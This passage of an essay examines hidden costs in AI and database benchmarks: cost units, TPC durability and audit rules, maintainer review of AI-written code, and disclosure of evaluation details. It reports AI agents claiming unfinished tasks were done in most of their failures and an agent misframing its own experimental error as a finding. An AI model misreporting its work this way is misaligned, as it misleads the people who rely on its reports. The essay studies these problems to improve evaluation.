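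Going from 6 to 1,024 samples raised o3's score by an average of about 1.6 points per doubling. Nearly all of the gain could have come in the first few doublings, and results at only two budgets are not enough to tell whether it did.

### Dollars, tokens, operations, time and energy

The shape of a cost curve depends on whether it plots dollars or tokens. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for accuracy and dollars in only one benchmark, but on the frontier for accuracy and tokens in three of eight. It used few tokens for the accuracy it achieved, but each token was expensive.

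An invented comparison shows how this happens. Two models answer the same 1,000 questions equally well. The small one uses 20 billion weights to process each token and the large one uses 400 billion. Each weight takes roughly two arithmetic operations per token:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 40 million | 5 million |
| Arithmetic operations | 1.6 × 10^18 | 4 × 10^18 |
| Price per million tokens | $1 | $12 |
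| Total price | $40 | $60 |
| Elapsed time | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |

The large model uses one-eighth as many tokens as the smaller one but two and a half times as many operations. If its maker halves its price for a month, the large model becomes the cheaper of the two, even though the computation hasn't changed.

**Dollars** are the right unit for a buyer. But prices change (ARC Prize's assumed price for o3 changed twice), and a company may sell a model below cost to win customers. Comparing dollar figures from different years also combines the effects of better models and cheaper hardware.

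**Token counts** stay the same when prices change. They are useful for comparing two settings of one model, but not for comparing models of different sizes. Developers also split text into tokens differently, so the same paragraph might be 100 tokens for one model and 130 for another.

**Operations** come closer to measuring the amount of computation, and are useful to researchers who want to know whether a method is efficient regardless of hardware. But a count of operations leaves out the time and energy a processor spends moving data, which can be considerable. It also counts a rough calculation with 8-bit numbers the same as a precise one with 32-bit numbers, although the rough one takes much less time and energy. Outsiders usually can't count the operations of a model whose size is secret.

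**Elapsed time** matters to anyone waiting for an answer, but it doesn't show how much work was done in parallel. The higher setting of o3 used 170 times as many tokens as the lower one but took only about 11 times as long. With enough machines, the difference in time could have been even smaller.

**Energy** matters for electricity bills and the climate, and it seems to offer a common unit for people and machines. ARC Prize paid the people who tried its games $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $12.78 per game before bonuses. It also calculated that the energy a player's brain used would cost about 0.067 cents per game at the price of electricity, which is about 19,000 times less than the payment.

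ARC Prize considers the energy figure a closer comparison with AI, but the players' fee is a better match for the costs it reports for Astra. Those costs are in dollars at the model's selling price, which has to cover chips, buildings and staff as well as energy. The energy figure would be a fair comparison if the AI's figure were also for energy alone.

ARC-AGI-3 adds another unit, the number of moves. At maximum effort, in the scaffold that kept its reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. Counting moves measures how much experience of a game a player needs to learn it, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence. It doesn't measure computation between moves, so a system that calculated for a week before each move could still get a perfect score.

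No single unit suits every reader, but evaluators can give most readers what they need by publishing the token count, price and elapsed time together. This takes little extra work because the software that runs the test can record all three.

### What 10,000 agents show about one

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took about 10,000 agents and 88 hours. If all the agents ran the whole time, that was 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for one agent running continuously. Total hours don't measure computation, however, because one agent might produce a hundred times as many tokens an hour as another.

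The result proves that the system could solve a famous problem at that scale, but it provides very little evidence of how often the system would succeed with fewer agents. Suppose that each agent had worked alone, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the proof. The chance that at least one of 10,000 agents would find it would have been 63 percent. A university department that could afford 100 agents would have had a chance of about 1 percent, and a mathematician with one agent would have had almost none.

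OpenAI's staff moved the agents between problems and passed on useful ideas, so the agents did not work independently. The true chance of success could therefore have fallen faster or more slowly as the team got smaller. A single success can't show which, because it would be unsurprising whether the whole effort had a 30 percent or a 95 percent chance of working. To find out what ordinary users can expect, an evaluator would have to give teams of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents several problems of similar difficulty and count the failures as well as the successes.

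Mathematics also suits large searches unusually well, because people and software can check a proof. If 10,000 agents each wrote a plan for saving a failing company, the owner would have no comparable way to check which was best, and the extra 9,999 plans might be of little use.

For some purposes, one expensive success is enough. A theorem only needs to be proved once, so finding a proof can be worth an enormous cost. But a company that processes insurance claims pays for computation on every claim, so it needs to know the cost and success rate of a typical run.

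Costs can also fall so quickly that an exceptional result becomes ordinary. In December 2024, a score of 87.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 cost $4,560 a puzzle. By February 2026, anyone could use Claude Opus 4.6 to score 93.0 percent for $1.88 a puzzle. But developers can practice on hundreds of public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so this drop in cost is weak evidence of how soon a mathematician with a small budget could repeat something like the Navier–Stokes run.

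## Durability and work left until after the test

A company that knows the price of processing each insurance claim with an AI system can still underestimate the total cost, because its staff may have to fix the system's mistakes. Most AI tests leave out any work done after the system reports that it has finished. Database makers have long known that a system can look faster by reporting completion too early, and the TPC's rules include a check for this.

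### When a bank transfer is finished

Suppose a customer moves $500 from savings to checking. The database first changes both balances in memory. Memory is fast but loses its contents when the power fails, so before confirming the transfer, the database writes a record of it to a log on disk. If the machine then crashes, the database can restart and use the log to redo the transfer. Durability is this guarantee that completed work survives a failure.

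Writing to the log might take 5 milliseconds. A program that makes one transfer after another, and waits for each confirmation, can then make at most 200 transfers a second. If the database instead confirmed each transfer immediately and wrote to the log once a second, the program might make 5,000. The database would look 25 times as fast, but a power failure could erase up to 5,000 transfers that the bank had already confirmed. (Databases can recover much of the lost speed safely by writing many customers' records to the log together, as long as each customer still waits for the write.)

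TPC-C, which measures how many orders a system processes per minute, requires testers to prove that confirmed orders survive a failure. A separate computer keeps a list of every order the database confirms. While the simulated users are working, the tester crashes the machine, wipes its memory or disables a disk. After the restart, every order on the list must still be in the database. The database may also contain a few orders that aren't on the list, because a failure can come after it saves an order but before it confirms it.

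Under the rules, a vendor can keep the log in memory instead of on disk, provided the memory has its own battery and the battery lasts long enough to copy the log to permanent storage. Early confirmation is acceptable if the record is already safe when the confirmation is sent.

TPC-H has a similar check, although its workload is mostly queries. The tester cuts the power while the system is processing updates, restarts it and checks that every update the system had confirmed is still there. Passing doesn't raise the score, but a vendor can't publish a result without passing.

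### Work postponed during a long run

A database can keep every confirmed order safe and still postpone work. Once the log is on disk, the changed records can stay in memory until a checkpoint, when the database copies them to their permanent places on disk. This copying slows its other work. A vendor could keep the slowdown out of its results by running a short test that ends before the first checkpoint. Customers would still experience the slowdown later, and after a crash they would wait longer for a restart because the database would have more of its log to work through.

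Suppose a system processes 100,000 orders a minute between checkpoints and 70,000 during them, and a 10-minute checkpoint starts every 30 minutes. A 20-minute test that falls between checkpoints would measure 100,000 orders a minute, but the average over two hours is 90,000.

TPC-C used to require a run of only 20 minutes. Version 5.0, which the council made official in February 2001, raised this to two hours, according to the revision history in TPC (2010). The speed must be steady and represent what the system could sustain for eight hours. Checkpoints can be no more than 30 minutes apart, so a two-hour run includes about four. Testers must also include the price of enough storage for 60 days of orders.

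TPC-DS detects another kind of postponed work by running its queries again after new data arrives. Suppose one system takes 3 hours to answer the queries, 2 hours to add a batch of sales and update its summaries, and 3 hours to answer the queries again. A second system also takes 3 hours for the first run, but it adds the sales in 20 minutes by putting them in a separate file without updating its summaries. It then has to search that file for almost every query, so its second run takes 5 hours. The first system finishes in 8 hours and the second in 8 hours and 20 minutes. Without the second run, the second system would have won, with a total of 3 hours and 20 minutes against 5 hours.

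The 2006 formula would have put the first system slightly ahead. The current formula uses a geometric mean, so cutting update time to a sixth outweighs making queries take a third longer. The second system therefore scores about 46 percent higher if both rounds of updates take the same time and everything else is equal. The repeated run still reveals the postponed work, but the formula gives it too little weight. Work postponed during the second round of updates never slows anything in the test, because no queries follow that round.

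TPC-DS also requires the tester to make a storage device fail during the run. The system has to continue with all its data available, so it must already have been keeping a second copy. In 2018 the TPC reworded this rule to require testers to "demonstrate" the protection instead of "guarantee" it. A year later it clarified which drive had to fail, presumably to stop testers from choosing one that hardly mattered. The 2018 revisions also clarified what a system may do between the timed phases, when it could otherwise do postponed work without that work being timed.

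### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI agents also report success too early. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a test in which agents carry out office procedures across several applications, and a program checks the final state of each application. In one analysis, an Opus model had reported the task done in 72 percent of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84 percent and a Gemini model in 91 percent. Zapier sells automation software, and newer models have come out since, but the check is a good one. Someone who relies on the agent's report may believe that unfinished work is done, just as a bank customer may believe that a confirmed transfer went through after it has vanished.

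Even when the report is true, an agent's change to a program might pass every test but duplicate 300 lines of existing code. The next programmer then has to make every correction to that code twice, much as the second database had to search an extra file for every query.

The comparison has limits because code quality is harder to test than whether a transfer survives a crash. A tester can cut the power at any time and get a clear result. Competent people disagree about whether code is good enough, and a fault may stay hidden until somebody changes a related part a year later. Leaving work to others is also often fine. A manager who asks for a rough draft expects to edit it, so the editing is hidden only if readers of the score would think the draft was ready to send.

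### Would a maintainer accept the code?

METR (2026), a research nonprofit, had four software maintainers review 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest from late 2025. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project, and these four came from three of the 12 projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 fixes by human programmers without being told which changes came from people. Their projects had originally accepted all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68 percent in this review. METR treated this as the best rate a contributor could expect and divided each model's rate by it, so a model with 34 percent of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50 percent.

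Even with this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 points below their benchmark scores, compared with 35 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. Some of these were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke something else or did not fix the reported problem.

An acceptance rate doesn't show how much work remains, since a rejected change may need anything from a new variable name to a complete rewrite. METR therefore also asked the maintainers how close each change was to being acceptable. The results were much the same when it counted any change more than 80 percent of the way there as a success, so minor complaints can't explain most of the gap.

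METR made the test easier for the models by removing leftover debugging files and telling the maintainers not to object to missing tests. But the agents were also at a disadvantage, because they could not respond to comments and revise their work, as human contributors usually do. METR expects that better prompts and feedback would solve many of the problems.

Some of the benchmark's tests reject correct fixes. OpenAI points out that this is partly because programmers often write tests for one particular change, after long discussions that the model never sees. This doesn't seem to have affected METR's result much. The maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 tasks and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

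### FrontierCode

The coding company Cognition has built a benchmark around the maintainers' decision. *Introducing FrontierCode* describes the first version, for which more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The graders check whether the code works, but also its style, the quality of its tests and whether it changes anything it shouldn't.

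Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has stricter standards and larger tasks. Compared with version 1.1, the model solutions change 67 percent more files and 89 percent more lines of code. A submission earns points for each requirement it meets, but it gets zero if it fails any requirement that would block a merge. Scores fell for all six models that Cognition compared on both versions:

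| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The gap between the best and worst of the six models grew from 7.6 points to 21.6. A buyer who had seen only the older scores would have thought the models left maintainers with similar amounts of work. In its November announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported that the model scored 49.1 percent on version 2.0, the highest in the company's comparison.

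These percentages are average scores in which blocked submissions count as zero, so they don't show what share of changes a maintainer would accept. A model could score 45 percent by producing many nearly finished changes, if half of its submissions were blocked and the others earned 90 percent of the points. It could also score 45 percent by earning that much on every submission, without producing any nearly finished changes. Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in what the benchmark rewards. Outsiders have had trouble judging the benchmark's quality, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* gives that version the verdict "Not enough info".

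### Work judged by an employer or a client

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in the first round, in October 2026. Graders applied the standards they would use for an employee, and a score of 100 percent meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

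Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent, yet Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22 percent of its runs produced no answer, then presented this as an important finding about the models it was testing. A colleague would have had to notice the error, repeat the experiment and rewrite the conclusions, which could take longer than a reader would expect from a score of 65 percent.

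Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making exercise because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, leaving almost no work to do afterward. Epoch now partly automates that step.

A second round in November included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points less than Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach the level expected of a contractor when analyzing a data center. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better work by people, so a company can't simply have a model review its own work.

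The Remote Labor Index applies a client's standard to 240 freelance projects that people had already completed for pay. Human raters compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the project counts as automated only if the agent's work is at least as good. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* quotes a researcher's example of a window design that looks attractive but that no client would pay for, because its dimensions are wrong.

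When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. By the middle of 2026 the best score was only 4.17 percent, according to HCAMag. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The share of projects that need no further work has risen quickly, although the best model still fails on more than half of the projects.

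Maintainers, employers and raters all judge the work soon after the agent delivers it. If the agent gets a window's dimensions wrong by two centimeters, a rater may miss the error, and the client will discover it when the builder tries to fit the window.

### What three saved hours are worth

Suppose an agent writes a change to a program that would have taken a programmer 3 hours. The programmer spends 2 hours reviewing it. In a quarter of cases, a fault still gets through and takes 4 hours to repair later. If W is the writing time saved, R the review time, p the chance of a repair and F the time a repair takes, then:

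**Expected saving = W − R − p × F**

This gives 3 − 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 0 hours. The team would have done just as well without the agent, even if every change had passed the benchmark's tests.

The team might not notice for a while. If it makes 100 such changes in January, it saves 300 hours of writing and spends 200 on review, so it seems to be 100 hours ahead at the end of the month. The 100 hours of repairs come later, and may fall to people who never used the agent.

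Small differences in these figures greatly affect the time saved. If only 10 percent of the changes need repair, the average saving is 36 minutes per change. Cutting the review to 1 hour would save an hour per change at the original repair rate, but a quicker review will probably miss more faults. If half of the changes then needed repair, the saving would be zero again.

People's code also needs review and repair, so a fair comparison has to include that work. Suppose a colleague would have spent 1 hour reviewing the programmer's own version, and 10 percent of such versions would have needed a 4-hour repair. The agent then adds only 1 hour of review and 0.6 hours of repair, so it saves 1.4 hours per change. METR adjusts for the maintainers' treatment of human fixes for the same reason.

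METR found in early 2025 that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. This surprised many experts because the best models could already solve about half of SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR considers the result slightly less surprising now that it has seen how maintainers judge code that passes the benchmark.

### A durability test for AI output

A durability test would measure how much time people spend on a piece of work after the agent reports it finished, and compare this with the time they spend on similar work done by people.

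Evaluators can do the first part immediately by having reviewers who don't know who wrote each piece of work record how long they take to check it and bring it up to the standard they would accept. METR already asked its maintainers to record their review time and to estimate how long each fix would take to write from scratch. Recording repair time as well would provide most of the data required for the formula.

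Evaluators could add a step modeled on the second query run in TPC-DS. After the agent finishes, a programmer who hasn't seen the code makes a further change that depends on it. Another programmer makes the same change to a version written by a person. If the change takes 5 hours in the agent's version and 4 in the person's, the agent's code has added an hour of work that no test of the original change would detect. The evaluator would need many pairs of programmers, because people work at different speeds.

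Some faults come to light only through use, so the evaluator also has to follow the work for a time and record every fault, withdrawal and hour of repair. The length of the wait depends on how quickly faults appear. Suppose half of those that will ever appear do so within three months, half of the rest in the next three months, and so on:

| Time since the work was accepted | Share of faults found |
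|---|---|
| 1 month | 21% |
| 3 months | 50% |
| 6 months | 75% |
| 12 months | 94% |

Six months would be a reasonable compromise for ordinary software under these assumptions. The evaluator would need to follow about 100 changes by agents and 100 by people to tell a repair rate of 25 percent from one of 10 percent.

By then, the developer may have replaced the model. The evaluator could publish an estimate after one month, using older models as a guide. If the number of faults found in the older models' changes was 3.6 times as high after six months as after one, as in the table, the evaluator would multiply the new model's first-month count by 3.6. This estimate would be too low if newer models avoid the obvious faults and leave mostly subtle ones, which take longer to find. The evaluator should therefore keep tracking faults in the work and correct the estimate.

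Waiting exposes a fault only if something triggers it in the meantime. Suppose an agent repairs the library software that gave wrong due dates after December 31, but its new code ignores leap years. The library would not notice until February 2028. A tester can find the fault the same afternoon by setting the computer's clock forward. Database testers similarly cut the power instead of waiting for an outage. If an agent advises on which product to launch, the evaluator can't speed up the test this way and has to wait for the sales figures.

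## Disclosure, audit and penalties

Readers can account for hidden work only if somebody reports it. When the TPC published TPC-A in 1989, it required a full disclosure report with every result, so that rivals and customers could see how the vendor had run the test. Over the next four years, the TPC found this was not enough and added a way to challenge results, then rules for advertising, and finally auditors.

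### What each step fixed

The reports dealt with the secrecy of the TP1 years, when vendors could drop a requirement without telling anyone. But Shanley recounts that rivals began complaining as soon as the first results came out, and nobody had the authority to rule on their complaints.

During 1990 and 1991 the council gave its Technical Advisory Board, which until then had only advised, the job of investigating disputed results. Since then, any company or member of the public has been able to challenge a result. The board recommends a decision, and the full council votes on it. If the council finds a serious violation, it immediately removes the result from the official list. The voters are member companies, and many compete with the accused, so they have both the expertise to find a violation and a motive to look for one.

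This process covered the tests but not what companies said about them. By the spring of 1991 vendors were running large advertising campaigns whose claims often went well beyond their results, a practice called "benchmarketing". In June the council adopted fair-use rules, which require anyone publicizing a TPC result to be accurate, include whatever readers need to know and be careful with the details. Shanley thought the rules had stopped most companies from claiming results they did not have, but admitted that the press and customers wanted the council to go further.

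The council still enforces these rules. In September 2009, the TPC's *Transaction Processing Performance Council Reprimands Oracle Corporation for Violations* (2009) announced a fine and an order to take corrective action. The fine was $10,000, for a newspaper advertisement, according to eWeek's *Oracle Fined, Reprimanded for Unsubstantiated Benchmark Claim in Ad* (2009). That is small compared with the hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars that Shanley says companies spend on running TPC tests, so the public reprimand was probably the heavier penalty.

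In 2020 Nvidia announced that its machines had "shattered" a TPC test of big data analysis, running the smaller version 37 times as fast as the previous record holder. In January 2021 the TPC accused Nvidia of altering the test and failing to submit official results, according to BigDATAwire's *TPC Accuses Nvidia of Violating Rules in Benchmark Test* (2021). Nvidia denied any wrongdoing and said it was working with the TPC to submit official results.

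Penalties of this kind come after the publicity, when a competitor may already have lost sales because of a false claim. For that reason, the council took a last step in 1993, after the dispute over Oracle's discrete transactions, and required a certified auditor to approve each result before the vendor could submit or advertise it. Members could still challenge results as a second check, and the TPC's *Disclosure Requirements* for TPC-D gave them sixty days after the vendor filed a result to do so.

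### Inside a TPC-DS disclosure

A full disclosure report for TPC-DS is a folder of files. The TPC wants it to contain enough for a customer to reproduce the result.

The vendor has to include executable scripts that created the tables, loaded the data and ran the queries. If an engineer clicked through menus instead, the report must describe every step. The vendor must also supply any software it wrote for the benchmark, but for ordinary commercial products it only has to tell readers where to get them. File names such as "1" and "2" are unacceptable because a casual reader couldn't tell what the files contain.

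The report lists every setting that differs from the default in the database, the operating system and any other software included in the price. If an engineer changed a setting more than once, readers must be able to see when each change happened and what the new value was. Without this rule, a vendor could turn off a safeguard to load the data faster, turn it on again before the test and report only the final value.

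The price list covers hardware, software and maintenance. One clause of the specification requires a one-year price, but the summary page template still specifies a three-year price. If later price changes worsen the system's price-performance ratio by at least 2 percent, the vendor must report the new ratio within 30 days.

The score includes the time spent on the load and the queries, but not on anything the system does between them. Even in a short gap, a vendor could read the summaries into memory, ready for the first queries. One requirement is therefore that the report disclose all activity in the gap, with the scripts or a log of the commands. An AI test would have the same gap if an agent could read through a project's code before the tester started counting tokens.

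The report also gives the fastest, slowest and median time for each query, so readers can look for a suspiciously fast query, as they did with matrix300.

### Who pays the auditor, and what the auditor checks

*Database benchmarks* (Szárnyas, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the vendor runs the test and writes the report, and an auditor validates both. The vendor chooses and commissions the auditor, and so presumably pays for the audit. Szárnyas has helped run a similar council for graph databases, the Linked Data Benchmark Council (LDBC), and now works for a database vendor.

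To limit the conflict of interest, the TPC bars auditors from gaining anything from the outcome beyond their fee. Neither the vendor nor a supplier of any part of the system can own the auditing company. The auditor also can't have worked as a paid consultant on the system's performance in the test. Auditors might still lose customers if they reject a lot of results, but approving bad results exposes them to a successful challenge from the vendor's competitors.

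Auditors can repeat runs, add checks of their own and test durability. The TPC-DS checklist includes several checks for hidden work:

- The auditor picks ten queries at random from each stream and verifies that the test software filled in their blanks correctly.
- The auditor builds a second copy of each stored summary and compares it with the one the system kept up to date during the test. If the system had postponed its updates, the two would differ.
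- The auditor makes sure that the system could not use any equipment missing from the price list.

Szárnyas also shows a query in which meaningless strings replace the table and column names. The question and the data are the same, so a database with no stored plan for the benchmark's query takes just as long to answer it. Renaming would remove the advantage of a database that recognizes the query and uses a stored plan. An AI evaluator could similarly rename the functions and files in a programming task.

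The auditor does not have to verify the final price of a new product, because vendors usually set it just before the announcement. The auditor confirms in a public letter that the result follows the rules, but the public may not get a detailed account of the checks.

### How SPEC manages without an auditor

SPEC has no independent auditors for its processor benchmarks. Its rules rely on testers being honest and on other people being able to reproduce the results. SPEC encourages testers to let its committee review their results and publish them on SPEC's website, but testers may also publish elsewhere without a review.

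In that case, any SPEC member can ask for the raw files, and the tester has ten working days to supply them. The files then become public. SPEC gives the example of a company that claims a score of 1,000, until a competitor requests the files and discovers that the system used 50 chips. The competitor can then advertise that its own machine scored 999 with only 25 chips.

SPEC also allows estimates, for instance for a chip that doesn't exist yet, but "est." or "estimated" must appear beside every estimated number, not just in a footnote.

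The tester is responsible for setup work even if nobody remembers doing it. SPEC gives the example of a company whose standard installation script makes 73 documented changes to a computer and 278 undocumented ones, 34 of them forgotten. The tester has to find and disclose the 17 changes that affect performance, including four of the forgotten ones. In the example, the tester gives up on the script and installs everything from scratch.

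Peer review costs much less than an audit, and competitors are highly motivated to find problems. But they can miss something deep inside a compiler. More than 2,600 results had used Intel's xalancbmk transformation before SPEC ruled against it. An auditor who examined one machine at a time might have missed it too.

SPEC's approach also depends on competitors being able to buy the same server and repeat the test. Competitors can't buy a copy of an AI company's training data, and if the model runs on the company's own computers, it may have changed since the published test.

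### Why many vendors skip the official process

The TPC charges a filing fee of $500 to $2,500 per result, which would hardly deter a large company. Preparing a result takes far more time and money than filing it. According to Szárnyas, an LDBC audit usually takes three to four months, partly because some vendors begin without having read the specification properly.

The 68-page pricing rules assume that the customer pays for three years of round-the-clock support with a four-hour response time. Szárnyas considers this a poor fit for cloud databases, which many customers rent as they need them. Szárnyas dates the TPC-DS workload to 2011, but nobody published an audited result for it until 2018.

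Vendors can get a benchmark result more easily than through a TPC audit. ClickBench, which the database company ClickHouse designed and maintains, takes little more than one command to run. A fast system finishes in under 20 minutes, and the tester then submits the result online. A vendor's own benchmark with few restrictions offers much weaker guarantees than a TPC audit, but buyers can use this one to compare more than 75 systems.

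Vendors can also run a TPC workload unofficially, but wherever they present the results, the TPC requires them to state that the results are not comparable with official ones. The disclaimer is easy to add, and readers can see from it that nobody has audited the number.

### What AI evaluations disclose now

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) began with two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. The evaluations used different scaffolds, and after an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which score to cite.

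They decided to check how much well-known benchmark papers disclose about their own tests. One person read each paper and its public code once, and scored five kinds of information as 1 (disclosed), 0.5 (partly disclosed) or 0 (absent). The researchers had planned to cover 15 papers, but problems with access reduced the number to 12, of which eight introduced benchmarks for agents:

| Information | Disclosed | Partly disclosed | Absent |
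|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the benchmark, tasks used and grading method | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Scaffold and computing environment | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Model settings | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Cost of running the model | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Numbers and types of failure | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The eight agent papers averaged 0.38, and the four older papers, on question-and-answer and programming tests, averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers fully described its computing environment, because none gave a digest, a fingerprint calculated from the exact contents of the software package. Some gave only a tag, a label that the package's owner can move to a different version, so someone who follows the same instructions a year later may run different software without knowing it.

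This was a small pilot, and a second reader could reasonably have changed several scores. The original SWE-bench paper, for example, got 0 for its scaffold because it did not describe one. Marking that item as not applicable would have raised the paper's average from 0.20 to 0.25. The audit covered only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, not the companies that now advertise scores on them. A second reader is unlikely to overturn the finding on cost, because the closest any of the eight papers came to reporting it was a rough count of calls to the model.

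Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements. They therefore recommend that the testing software record the omitted information automatically, and they wrote about 30 lines of code to do this for each of two open-source agents.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a project introduced in June, covers far more results. It combines existing databases of benchmarks, test runs and models, so developers don't have to fill in another form. Each score has a path showing exactly what it measures. For instance, the path for GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" shows that this is its accuracy on MATH-500, a particular set of problems, as reported by Artificial Analysis.

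The cards then show whether the record has the settings needed to repeat the test, how well the benchmark is documented, who reported the score, and whether other reports of the same score agree. A summary view describes any problem in plain language, and a research view lists the missing details. The cards do not include grades or a pass mark.

Reuel and colleagues applied this system to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. In 96.5 percent of the cases they examined, at least one basic setting was missing, such as the token limit or the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. For the 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both developers and outsiders, the outsiders' records contained an average of 16.6 percent of the basic settings, and the developers' records contained none. Some of the missing settings may appear in documents outside the databases, but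 readers would have to search for them.

For 98.2 percent of the pairings, only one party had reported a score, so most scores cannot be checked against another. Where several organizations had measured the same thing, their results differed by more than the project's 5 percent threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because agents' scores can vary by several points between identical runs and the threshold does not account for this.

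### System cards and the law

AI companies describe many of their own tests in system cards, which they publish with new models. The cards can run to hundreds of pages, but each company decides what to include.

The law requires some disclosure, mostly about safety and often only to regulators. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document how it tested the model and what it found, and give the documentation to the authorities on request. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must describe its evaluation methods in detail. The maximum fine, 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, is far larger than the TPC's $10,000.

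California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Neither law requires a company that advertises a coding score to publish how many attempts it made or how much each answer cost. Ordinary laws against misleading advertising may apply, but someone would first have to discover that the claim was misleading.

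### A one-page disclosure

Suppose a company announces that its AI agent can repair 70 percent of the faults in a test of payroll software. An independent firm wrote the 300 tasks, keeps them private and started every run. The company could disclose the hidden work on one page:

| Entry | What the company discloses | Could an outsider with the tasks and the product verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 70% of 300 tasks, averaged over five runs that ranged from 67% to 73% | Yes, by repeating the test |
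| Exposure | The model trained on 12,000 artificial payroll faults but not on the test's tasks | No |
| Tuning | Engineers tried 40 prompts on 100 separate practice tasks; all preparation cost $400,000 | No |
| Scaffold | The company's own, version 3.2, with a limit of 60 steps and no web access; in a common public scaffold, the model scored 61% | Yes, if the company still offers version 3.2 |
| Human help | None during the runs; engineers fixed the test software for nine tasks beforehand | Partly, by repeating the test without help |
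| Attempts | Five complete runs, all included; a network failure stopped two others | Yes, from the testing firm's records |
| Computation | 1.9 million tokens, $4.10 and 22 minutes per task | Yes, from the bill |
| Later repair | For 60 changes that passed, review took 35 minutes each; nine needed a repair within three months, averaging two hours | Yes, but it would take three months |

A customer can learn more from this than from the score of 70 percent alone. The company's scaffold accounts for nine of the points, so someone who uses the model without it should expect about 61 percent. The repairs add an average of 18 minutes to each change, which brings the total to 53 minutes of a programmer's time. If the programmer could have fixed the fault in 40 minutes, the agent would save no time.

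The number of attempts is easy to verify only because the testing firm started every run. If the company had held the tasks, it could have run the test 30 times and reported the best five without an outsider noticing. Benchmark organizers who keep control of the tasks can therefore verify an entry that is otherwise among the hardest to check.

Exposure and tuning are harder to check. An auditor with access to the company's training data and records could check both, but couldn't be certain that the records were complete. Until an auditor has checked them, the page should label those entries as the company's own statements. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that leaderboards accept a file of this kind with each score and show which parts are missing.

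A leaderboard could also copy the TPC's most basic penalty by removing a result, and publicly explaining why, if a company has misstated an entry. This doesn't require a new law. Fines would be harder to impose because a company would first have to agree to rules that allowed them.

### Objections from developers

Developers may object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. A competitor could learn something from a description of the 12,000 training tasks, but less than from the tasks themselves, which the company does not have to publish. Database vendors disclose their settings and benchmark scripts while keeping their source code secret, and a TPC auditor can examine a system without publishing a detailed report. An AI company could similarly state that it had trained on payroll faults, give the number and let an auditor inspect the rest in confidence. The public would have to trust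 the auditor, but that is better than having to trust the seller.

Cost is a fair objection to a full audit of every score, which a small research group could not afford. But most of the page costs very little to fill in, because software can record the tokens, settings and number of runs. The entry for later repair is expensive because it takes programmers' time. In the example, reviewing and repairing the 60 changes took 53 hours. A company that wants to sell the agent to payroll departments can afford that, and a university group could leave the entry blank and say so.

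There is also a reason to fund some of this work publicly. Esposito and Zhang argue that whoever produces a good benchmark gets only part of its value to society, so private companies will invest too little in keeping tests valid. The same is probably true of audits, because buyers who don't pay for an audit still benefit from it.

The objection about speed is stronger. If an AI audit took three or four months, as LDBC's do, the company might have replaced the model before the auditor finished. But a company could publish its score on the first day marked "unaudited", as SPEC requires for estimates, and supply its records within ten working days if anyone asks. The TPC-DS rules also allow audits based on what has changed since an earlier one. If a company tests a new model with the same scaffold and tasks, the auditor can concentrate on the new training data and settings. Safety test results,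 however, should have an outside check before the release, because a warning that arrives afterwards may be too late.

An AI company can follow Esposito and Zhang's advice to disclose everything except the current test questions, which a report as complete as the TPC's would give away. It can include the payroll page, which reveals no tasks. The testing firm could also publish a cryptographic digest of the question file on the day of the test. Nobody can work out the questions from the digest, but once the firm retires and releases them, anyone can recompute the digest and confirm that the agent faced those questions.
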